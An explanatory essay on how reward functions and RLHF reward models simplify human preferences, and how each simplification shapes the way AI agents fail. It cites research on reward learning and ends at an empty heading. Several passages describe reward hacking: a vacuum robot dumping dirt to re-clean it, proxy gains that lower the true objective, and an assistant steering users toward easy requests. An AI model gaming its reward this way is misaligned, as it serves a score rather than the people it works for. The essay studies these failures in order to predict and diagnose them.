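# Simplified Models of Human Preferences and What They Do to Predicting and Diagnosing Agent Failures

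## What does it mean to reduce human preferences to a simple objective?

A simplified model of human preferences is a mathematical approximation of what people want, simple enough for a computer to optimise. Engineers need one whenever they train a system by reinforcement learning, because the system learns by trial and error to raise a score, and someone has to supply that score. People's preferences are hard to turn into a score because they are partly unspoken, they vary between people and situations, and people often discover them only when they see a result they dislike. So designers simplify, and their simplifications affect how the finished system fails and how easily anyone can foresee, explain or contain the failure.

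### A robot and three rooms

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its policy is a list of the rooms it cleans, so there are eight possible policies. A reward function gives each situation or outcome a number, which the agent is trained to maximize. If a clean attic earns 1, a clean bedroom 2 and a clean kitchen 3, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen scores 4.

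Suppose the owner cares about the three rooms equally, at 1 each. Those values are the true objective, the idealised function that would capture what she wants. (Whether real people have one is disputed.) The robot works from a proxy objective, the reward it actually has. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot may leave the kitchen dirty, but no change that raises its score can make the house worse for her. If she asks only for the attic, a change that raises the score can make the house worse. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, although she values those two together twice as much. A robot that switches from cleaning those two rooms to cleaning the attic raises the proxy objective while lowering the true one, which is the definition of reward hacking.

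Both requests sound like reasonable shorthand, and they differ only in the arithmetic. By Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb, a designer can leave details out if together they do not outweigh any single detail that stays in.

In some domains, a simple objective can state a person's goal completely. In chess, for example, the reward can be 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). The goal of housework is harder to specify. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. Difficulties of this kind led researchers to reward learning, in which the machine infers the reward function from people.

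### Two routes to a learned reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's observed behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good policy. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for a good policy given a reward function. If the robot watches its owner for a month and sees that she cleans the kitchen every evening and never cleans the attic, the algorithm looks for room values that, weighed against the effort of cleaning, would make her routine the best available.

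In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described a problem they called degeneracy, in which many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If someone walks to the kitchen, a reward that makes the trip barely worth the effort fits as well as one that makes it enormously worthwhile. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every action equally good. Their algorithms used heuristics to choose among the candidates. Later, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng narrowed the candidates by assuming that the expert maximises a weighted sum of known features. Driving was their example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. Its features might be speed and distance from other cars, which leaves the algorithm only the weights to find.

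Copying the person would be simpler than learning a reward, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) lists three situations in which researchers often prefer to learn one: the agent must outperform people, it must work in a new environment, or people must be able to interpret its goal. A copied cleaning routine is of little use in a house with a different floor plan, but the room values still apply. The robot should also serve the inferred reward without adopting it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if a robot learns that a person wants coffee in the morning, it should not come to want coffee itself.

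Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train an agent on tasks that people cannot demonstrate, because they only have to judge the agent's behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot body. They picked the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on those predictions while the contractors kept comparing new clips. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for most of the tasks, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

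Researchers soon carried the method over to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the three-step version that became the standard outline. Hired labelers first wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on them. Next the labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model, a network that scores outputs as a stand-in for human judgement, to predict the rankings. Finally they trained the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well, subject to a penalty for drifting from the model they had started with. Leaving out an optional extra term, the quantity to maximise for a prompt x and a response y is

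r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become twice as likely as it was costs 0.69β, and one that has become a hundred times as likely costs 4.6β. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, hence the usual name, KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used one to hold the model near its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues gave the reason as overoptimization, the stage of training after which further gains on the proxy come with losses on the true objective.

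Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this recipe to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which explains much of why the recipe spread. Models are now also trained against AI judges and automatic checks such as unit tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods and concludes that each still replaces the intended goal with an imperfect, lower-dimensional score. For human comparisons, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone still trains on pairwise rankings, and he finds inverse reinforcement learning "oddly absent" from the practice.

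### From choices to numbers

Both routes depend on a human model, an assumption about how a person's preferences produce the choices she makes. For comparisons the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes as the default for reward modelling. If option A has utility u(A) and option B has utility u(B), then

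P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / ( exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)) )

Suppose the owner compares a clip of the robot cleaning the kitchen, worth 2 to her, with one of it cleaning the attic, worth 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, under the model she picks the kitchen with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. The other 27% of her choices, when she picks the attic, are treated as noise.

Training reverses the calculation by estimating the unknown utilities from known choices. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the actual choice. If the model scores the kitchen 2 and the attic 1, the loss is 0.31 if she chose the kitchen and 1.31 if she chose the attic. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss.

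Utilities of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. A reward model's score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

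People make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer is, but the formula implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between the options grows. Christiano and colleagues, early users of the formula, therefore adjusted it by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the prediction in the kitchen example from 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

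### Four simplifications

A standard reward model makes four assumptions at once.

- The single-number assumption: one number can represent what a person wants.
- The noisy-choice assumption: her choices are imperfect attempts to make that number large.
- The shared-reward assumption: one reward function can serve many people.
- The few-attributes assumption: a handful of measured features can stand for everything that matters.

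People often conflate these assumptions, but each can fail while the others hold. A robot's owner may have preferences that fit a single number and still pick the wrong clip when she is tired. She and her husband may each have consistent preferences but disagree about the attic. Or they may agree on everything but give the robot a reward that counts dirt and omits the vase on the hall table.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses a different division, with four "preferentist" theses. The first, that people approximately maximise a utility function, combines the single number with the noisy choice. Another covers the aggregation of many people's preferences. The other two concern what a rational or well-aligned machine ought to do, and none of the four isolates the problem of missing attributes. This division suits a philosophical critique. For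 tracing a particular failure, it helps to separate the single number, the noisy choices, the aggregation and the missing attributes, since each calls for a different repair.

Reducing preferences to a single number is appealing because it makes any two outcomes comparable and settles every trade-off in advance, as an optimiser requires. Theorems also show that preferences which obey certain axioms can be represented by a utility function. Lambert acknowledges that reducing preferences to rewards made the optimisation tractable, but blames the same step for many of the biases in RLHF, since helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all end up in one score. The assumption that any two outcomes are comparable can also lead researchers to discard evidence against it. In the 2017 experiments, contractors could mark two clips as impossible to compare, and the researchers left those pairs out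 of the data.

The noisy-choice assumption tolerates mistakes. If a method assumes perfect choices, one slip by the owner rules out her real preferences, while under a noisy model the slip only makes them somewhat less likely. The general form is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows without limit, she always chooses the best option. This β is separate from the penalty strength above. Bradley-Terry is the case of two options with β equal to 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended the same formula to demonstrations, comparisons, explicitly stated rewards and even remarks in ordinary language, so it can handle nearly any evidence a person provides. However, Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human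 Models*, observe that an accurate model of human behaviour is still an open research problem after decades of work in cognitive science and behavioural economics.

Researchers train one shared reward model mostly to make better use of limited data. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and each ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, so pooling gave them far more data than any one labeler could have produced. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When the researchers split them into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of a group left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups included. Sharing a reward model therefore lost little accuracy among these labelers, but they had all passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues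 describe it as alignment to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people". *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the pooling as aggregation, in which a single scalar function has to approximate the choice frequencies of a whole population.

The few-attributes assumption reduces the data needed, because learning three room values takes far fewer observations than learning a complete description of a household. However, the resulting model leaves out every other attribute. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that knocks over a vase because the route is quicker, and they observe that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to all the others. Large neural reward models need no hand-written list of features, but they can still learn only the distinctions their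 data and capacity allow. Wang and colleagues describe a flawed evaluator that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

### Three tasks for a model of preferences

Any model leaves things out, so the four assumptions need a more exacting test than literal truth. The test here is how well they help people predict, diagnose and cope with failures. An assumption may help with one task and hinder another. For example, an engineer can use a single number to calculate which policy scores highest, but she can't tell from that number which attribute produced the score.

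Failure needs to be defined without presupposing a true objective. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) does this by calling a reward function misspecified when the policy the agent derives from it does not satisfy the user's expectations. This definition covers the case in which the user misunderstands how the environment works, so that no reward function she would endorse could bring about the outcome she wants.

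Predicting a failure means identifying it before it happens. For the three-room robot, anyone who knows the owner's true values can do this by listing the eight policies and checking whether the proxy and the true objective rank any pair in opposite orders. Nobody can list the policies of a language model or write down its users' true objective, so a prediction about one has to rely on less information. It is useful if it states which behaviour training will favour and under what conditions, early enough for someone to change the design. A general warning that any proxy may go wrong somewhere is correct, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to change.

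Diagnosis starts with a failure, such as a kitchen the robot left dirty, and looks for the cause. The reward may have left out the kitchen, the owner may have misjudged the clips, or the training may have merged her answers with those of a husband who never cooks. The reward may also have been correct, but the robot, trained in a different house, learned to go to the second door on the left. This would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent trained on a correct reward pursues some other goal in a new setting. A diagnosis succeeds when correcting the proposed cause removes the failure and correcting the other possible causes does not. Amodei and colleagues distinguish failures caused by a wrong objective, by a correct objective that is impractical to evaluate often, and by poor data or an inadequate model despite a correct objective. Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward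 Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, sorts the failures of reward models into misspecification, ambiguous preferences and misgeneralization. Assigning an actual failure to one of these categories is harder, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) warned that its own tools for inspecting a reward could miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security.

Coping means limiting the damage when the model of preferences is wrong in a way nobody has identified. The KL penalty is one attempt to do this. Another is to let the agent remain unsure of the reward and ask questions. Van Roy suggests that the story of King Midas could have ended well if the genie had checked whether Midas wanted his golden touch to apply to food. A successful method limits the harm while still letting the agent do a reasonable amount of work. A robot that avoids breaking vases by never leaving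 its charging station does no cleaning. Questions also use up the owner's attention, so a robot that checks with her before every room saves her very little effort.

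## Can a single number represent what a person wants?

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among lotteries are consistent in four ways behaves as if she were maximising a number. In a lottery, each outcome has some probability. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates some of the four conditions, called axioms, with an apple, a banana and some chocolate.

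- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. She can't lack a view.
- Transitivity: if she ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, she ranks the apple above the chocolate.
- Continuity: with that same ranking, there is some chance of an apple (and otherwise chocolate) that she finds exactly as good as a banana for certain.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

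If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, and only then, there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery she prefers. Continuity lets us measure her utilities. Suppose the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and she would swap a 70% chance of the apple, with the chocolate otherwise, for a certain banana. The banana's utility is then 0.7, so she should prefer it to an even chance of apple or chocolate, which has an expected utility of 0.5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so her numbers can't be compared with her husband's. The axioms also don't limit what she wants, so she could satisfy them even if she preferred filthy kitchens to clean ones.

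### Hard choices and circular ones

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between a democratic country, where she risks severe poverty, and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she prefers neither, she might be indifferent, which completeness allows. But any improvement breaks a tie, so an indifferent person would choose the secure country if she were offered an extra $100 there. If she still has no preference with the extra $100, she wasn't indifferent before, and completeness fails. This is called the small-improvement argument. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this insensitivity to small improvements as the mark of incommensurable values, which have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the result a preferential gap and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

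One reply is that she has a preference but doesn't know what it is. John Broome offered another in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), arguing that it may be vague which of two such options is better, much as it can be vague whether a man is bald. Which reading is right matters to anyone designing a robot that asks its owner questions. If the owner is unsure of her preference, more questions may reveal it, but if she has a gap, there is no preference to reveal.

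Another, more practical defence of completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Suppose she holds a visa for the secure country with the extra $100. She has no preference between that and the democratic country, so she may swap. She also has no preference between the democratic country and the secure one without the $100, so she may swap again. She has now lost $100 through two trades she had no reason to refuse. Johan Gustafsson used this kind of argument, called a money pump, to defend all four axioms. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen answered that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. This rule makes her choices depend on her past, and Gustafsson holds that a rational choice should depend only on what lies ahead. His principle seems harder to defend than the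 common-sense rule it forbids, so the money pump is weak evidence that a reasonable person must have complete preferences.

The classic evidence against transitivity comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance of winning and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, without numbers. Many participants ignored the slight difference in shading between neighbouring gambles and took the larger prize. But they took the better odds when choosing between the two ends of the series, where the difference in chances was obvious, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had picked his eight participants from a group of eighteen because they had leaned this way in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that cycles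 can occur but not how common they are.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed his data along with those of more than twenty other studies. They pointed out that a person whose mood shifts between several transitive rankings can produce circular preferences on average. Suppose she spends a third of her time with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. She then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Much of the data was consistent with shifting but transitive preferences. This explanation keeps transitivity but gives up the fixed ranking, so it doesn't help an engineer who has to fit one reward function to her choices. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit to that circle scores all three options equally, as if she were indifferent.

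Bowling and colleagues answer the psychological evidence differently, by separating a person's goals from how she pursues them. People may choose badly and still have goals that satisfy the axioms. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a reward-learning system has to infer those goals from behaviour alone.

### From a utility to a reward

A utility function scores a whole outcome, such as a year of housework. A reinforcement learning agent instead receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the expected total. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising this expected total. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues made the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. The formal results mostly concern Sutton's claim.

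They also mostly concern Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. Without that restriction, the four axioms are enough, because the designer can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility it brings about, and the rewards then add up to the utility. But calculating that change requires a record of the agent's entire history. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in utility between them by a fixed factor, from 0 to 1, that depends only on the step. For example, suppose a coin decides whether the owner gets a wonderful day or a dull one, and one of the two must begin with a ten-minute wait. If the factor for the wait is 1, the axiom requires that she not care which day begins with it.

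Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on what counts as a goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is one fixed policy, because the designer can give a reward of +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other. Engineers usually need the reward to rank mediocre policies correctly too, because training rarely finds the best one.

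In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, even in tiny environments. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, when the agent knows only its current position. Another is to take different actions in two different states. For example, a robot with a red cloth and a blue one must use one in the kitchen and the other in the bathroom, but it doesn't matter which goes where. For both routines to be optimal, the two cloths must be equally good in each room. But then using the red cloth in both rooms scores just as well. The problem goes away if the robot's state records which cloth it has already used.

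Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. An engineer can therefore check before training whether a Markov reward can express a precisely stated task in a small environment.

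*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines whether Markov rewards can express goals that people actually have. A cautious owner may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that no other Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across all possible histories, at least when future rewards keep half or more of their value at each step, as they nearly always do in practice. Another of their examples is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting point. A designer who knows the building can list the rooms from which the robot can get back to its charger and penalise the others. That list is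 wrong in a building with different stairs, and no single reward works in every building. An engineer can therefore predict that a robot trained on one building's list may strand itself in another.

These limits matter less for language models. In the method Ouyang and colleagues used, the reward model scores a complete response, so the score can depend on anything in it. But the score is still a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values are incomparable or incommensurable, and a longer memory doesn't change this.

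### Two values and three plans

Many complaints about representing preferences with a single number are complaints about weighted sums. Suppose the owner cares about cleanliness and quiet, and the robot has three plans.

| Plan | Cleanliness | Quiet | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum all day | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Stay switched off | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
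| Sweep gently | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

She wants the gentle sweep, but no weighting selects it. If the weights add up to 1, the sweep always scores 0.4, while one of the other plans scores as much as the larger weight, which is at least 0.5. Only negative weights could select the sweep, and they would mean that she wanted dirt or noise. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which is that weighted sums miss options where the Pareto frontier curves inward. The frontier is the set of options that can't be improved on one value without a loss on another.

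Maximising the lower of the two scores selects the sweep, and that lower score is also a single number. If she ranks lotteries by its expected value, her preferences satisfy all four axioms. The problem is therefore the weighted sum, and a designer can fix it while keeping a single objective.

The designer has to choose whether to apply the rule to average scores or to each day's scores. If the robot tosses a coin each morning between vacuuming and staying off, cleanliness and quiet both average 0.5, so the lower average is 0.5, which beats the sweep. But each day one of the two values scores 0, so the average of the daily lower scores is 0. The coin could suit an owner who wants a fair balance over the year, but not one who wants every day to be bearable. Skalse and Abate studied the rule that compares averages and proved that, outside degenerate cases, no Markov reward ranks policies as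 it does. More generally, they showed that a Markov reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum. Under the averages rule, the best next action may depend on which value has done worse so far, which a Markov reward does not record.

Constraints cause a similar problem. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average risk is at most 10. Route A has speed 1 and risk 5. Route B has speed 3 and risk 15, so the company must prefer A. Now suppose the taxi stays parked on a random half of all days, with speed and risk both 0. Route B's average risk falls to 7.5, so the company now prefers B. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained objectives don't always count as goals in their sense. One could equally conclude that the axiom is too strict, since a limit on average risk is an ordinary thing to want.

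### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a preference is only a ranking of two options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking. People prefer one answer to another because it is honest, or helpful, or funny, and these concepts take work to apply. Judging whether an action helped someone, for example, means working out what she was trying to do. A system that learns the rankings without the reasons may extend them to new cases in ways people would reject. Utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences deserve to be satisfied. People adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and an assistant that serves their current preferences may entrench the harm.

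Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose aligning each system with norms that fit its social role, such as the standards of a good assistant, and having the people affected negotiate and agree on those norms. An assistant would then have grounds to refuse a request that its user sincerely prefers. Someone must still judge whether the system followed the norms, and if training uses that judgement as a score, the system is again optimizing a proxy. However, the score would now measure what a role requires rather than what one person likes.

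Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely accept that a single number is enough for many tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check their mathematics homework, they readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort, so a reward specific to the task can represent their preferences well enough, provided the system's reach is also limited. But an agent that works across many tasks and adds up its rewards from all of them has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy. A capable assistant could fail in this way even if the reward for each task is correct. They suggest giving the agent preferential gaps between one sequence of tasks and another, so that it has no reason to seek out either, but admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

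Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common the utility-maximising approach is. They started with four influential papers, including the RLHF papers by Christiano and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered 13 questions about it. They judged that 87% of the papers used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values.

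The 87% is probably too high for alignment research as a whole. Papers that cite RLHF papers tend to use RLHF, and Smart and colleagues note that utility maximisation is built into the method. The readers agreed on this question 84.2% of the time, but much of that agreement would arise by chance when nearly every answer is yes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.365, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The finding supports the more modest claim that work that builds on RLHF usually takes the assumption for granted.

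### Conflict that looks like noise

Suppose the owner who wants the gentle sweep trains a reward model by comparing plans, and always picks the sweep over vacuuming and over staying off. If the model is a weighted sum without negative weights, the best Bradley-Terry fit sets both weights to zero and gives each of her choices a probability of 50%. An engineer would conclude that her feedback was random, although she was completely consistent. Allowing negative weights improves the fit, but only by penalizing both cleanliness and quiet. With both weights at −10, the model gives her choices a probability of 88%, but it would give its highest score to a house that is both dirty and noisy.

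A more flexible model could learn the lower-score rule, but flexibility doesn't help with a preferential gap. Suppose the would-be emigrant always chooses the secure country with $100 over the same country without it, but picks at random between either version and the democratic country. No three utilities fit these choices, because the random picks require the democratic country to equal both versions of the secure one, while her firm choice requires those versions to differ. If the data contain equal numbers of the three comparisons, the best fit predicts that she turns down the free $100 about 18% of the time. It also predicts that she chooses the secure country with $100 over the democratic one about 68% of the time, although she has no preference between them.

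More data of the same kind would not correct either error, and the score alone would not reveal them. An engineer can learn more by repeating comparisons. If the owner gives the same answer every time but the model still gives each option even odds, her carelessness is not the cause. If her answers vary, slightly improving one option helps to distinguish a near-tie from a gap in her preferences, because the improvement should tip her choice only in a near-tie. The incomparable pairs that Christiano and colleagues discarded would have been good candidates for this test.

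## What goes wrong when choices are read as noisy attempts to reach a goal?

Repeating a comparison shows how consistent a person's answers are, but consistent answers can still be mistaken. People put off dull work, misjudge risks and act on false beliefs, often erring in the same direction each time. The noisy-choice assumption can't represent these patterns because it treats every departure from a person's goals as a random slip. A method that relies on it must treat a repeated mistake as either noise or a preference. If the mistake is read as a preference, more data of the same kind will only strengthen that conclusion.

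### One routine, many explanations

Suppose the robot has watched its owner long enough to predict everything she does. She cleans the kitchen every evening and never touches the attic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked whether knowing her behaviour perfectly would be enough to work out her reward function. The robot also needs to know her planner, their term for whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all her skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function fit her if together they produce exactly what she does.

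Many different pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward sensibly, with ordinary human biases | A clean kitchen is worth more than a clean attic | Keep the kitchen clean |
| The same planner in reverse, working against its reward | A clean kitchen is worth less than a clean attic, and dirt is good | Make the kitchen dirty |
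| Takes whichever action pays most at that moment | 1 for each action she actually takes, 0 for any other | Copy her routine, mistakes included |
| Follows her routine whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |

Because a planner can ignore its reward, as in the last row, every reward function fits every behaviour. This goes beyond the degeneracy Ng and Russell described, which arises even when the person is perfectly rational. Watching a rational person in many environments can remove most of that degeneracy, since a reward that barely justifies a walk to the kitchen will not justify a walk to the shops. Watching her in more environments can't separate the first two rows of the table, because the reversed planner combined with the reversed reward matches her behaviour in every house.

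A robot that infers its owner's reward function from her behaviour could serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann borrowed a result from Everitt and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) about regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the robot follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the owner's behaviour. The robot can't rule out that reward function without an assumption about her planner.

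Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. One way to measure an explanation's simplicity is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here. Adding two minus signs to a program for the first row gives a program for the second, so the two are almost equally simple. The last two rows are close to the simplest explanations possible, because a short program can take any pair that fits, run its planner to obtain the owner's behaviour, and turn that behaviour into either row with a few more lines.

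They also conjectured that the sensible pair is more complex than the pairs in the last two rows, because a sensible account of a person has to state how biased she is, and her behaviour alone doesn't determine that. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state how much of each price reflects taste and how much reflects bias. People disagree about this, and they change their minds when someone gives them an argument or asks the questions in a different order. The conjecture is plausible, but the main problem would remain even if it were false, because the reversed pair would still be about as simple as the sensible one.

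One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes one character and every other pair takes millions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restricted their result to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign or running a planner, in short programs. Ordinary programming languages can do this, so the objection matters little in practice.

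Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that a reward-learning method needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as roughly rational. Observation can't supply these. They compared the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what a stranger wants, which Armstrong and Mindermann took as evidence that people share such assumptions.

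Boltzmann rationality is one normative assumption that excludes the reversed planner, because it requires that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The Bradley-Terry formula needs the same requirement. If an engineer reversed the sign of every utility and assumed that people tend to pick the worse option, the formula would predict the same choices. No engineer does this, so the theorem gives no reason to expect reward learning to learn the opposite of what people want. The theorem does limit diagnosis, because accurate predictions of an owner's choices don't confirm that a model has separated her wishes from her mistakes.

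### Good predictions from the wrong values

In practice, engineers pick a family of human models and keep the model in it that best predicts people's actions. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model on which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but if it gets two days of her schedule wrong, it is right only 98% of the time. The engineers would then keep the first model, and a robot that served the values inferred from it would give her additional boring tasks.

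They consider the objection that someone working towards a goal behaves differently in detail from someone enjoying herself, so the correct model should do better once it predicts those details. They reply with an example from language modelling. Models that looked only at short sequences of words predicted text better than models based on grammatical trees, although linguists believe that sentences have a tree structure. Neural networks have since displaced both, but the example still shows that a cruder model can predict better than one closer to the supposed mechanism.

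Long-term goals are also hard to infer from the available data. Internet companies have short records of very many people but few records that follow one person through a whole project. A company may know that a student reads her course notes every evening without knowing that she passed the exam and got an internship as a result. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and prioritizing their accuracy. For the person with the boring task, that would mean giving day 100 more weight than the other 99.

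The paper's most detailed example is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A day's work lowers her utility by 1, and an algorithm has to infer how much she values completing the task. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice does it on the last possible day.

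Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her behaviour. The first assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, this model gave a very high probability that the paper was worth less to her than the effort of doing the work. When she finally did the work, the estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because the model now treated her whole record as noise. The second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so doing the work tomorrow always looks better than doing it today. This model never gave a high probability that she didn't care about the paper.

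An assistant that used the first model might have dropped the paper from Alice's schedule on the sixth day, when she most needed a reminder. The jump at the end is useful for diagnosis. If one new observation overturns a model's confident estimate and raises its estimate of the noise, the model is probably missing a pattern in the person's behaviour. But the jump came only on the last day, and it would not have happened if Alice had missed the deadline.

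False beliefs cause similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. The same problem arises when people compare written answers. A labeler who picks an answer with an invented citation may believe that the citation is real, or she may not care about citations. Her choice is the same in both cases, but she would be upset to learn the truth only in the first.

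### A reassuring answer about small errors

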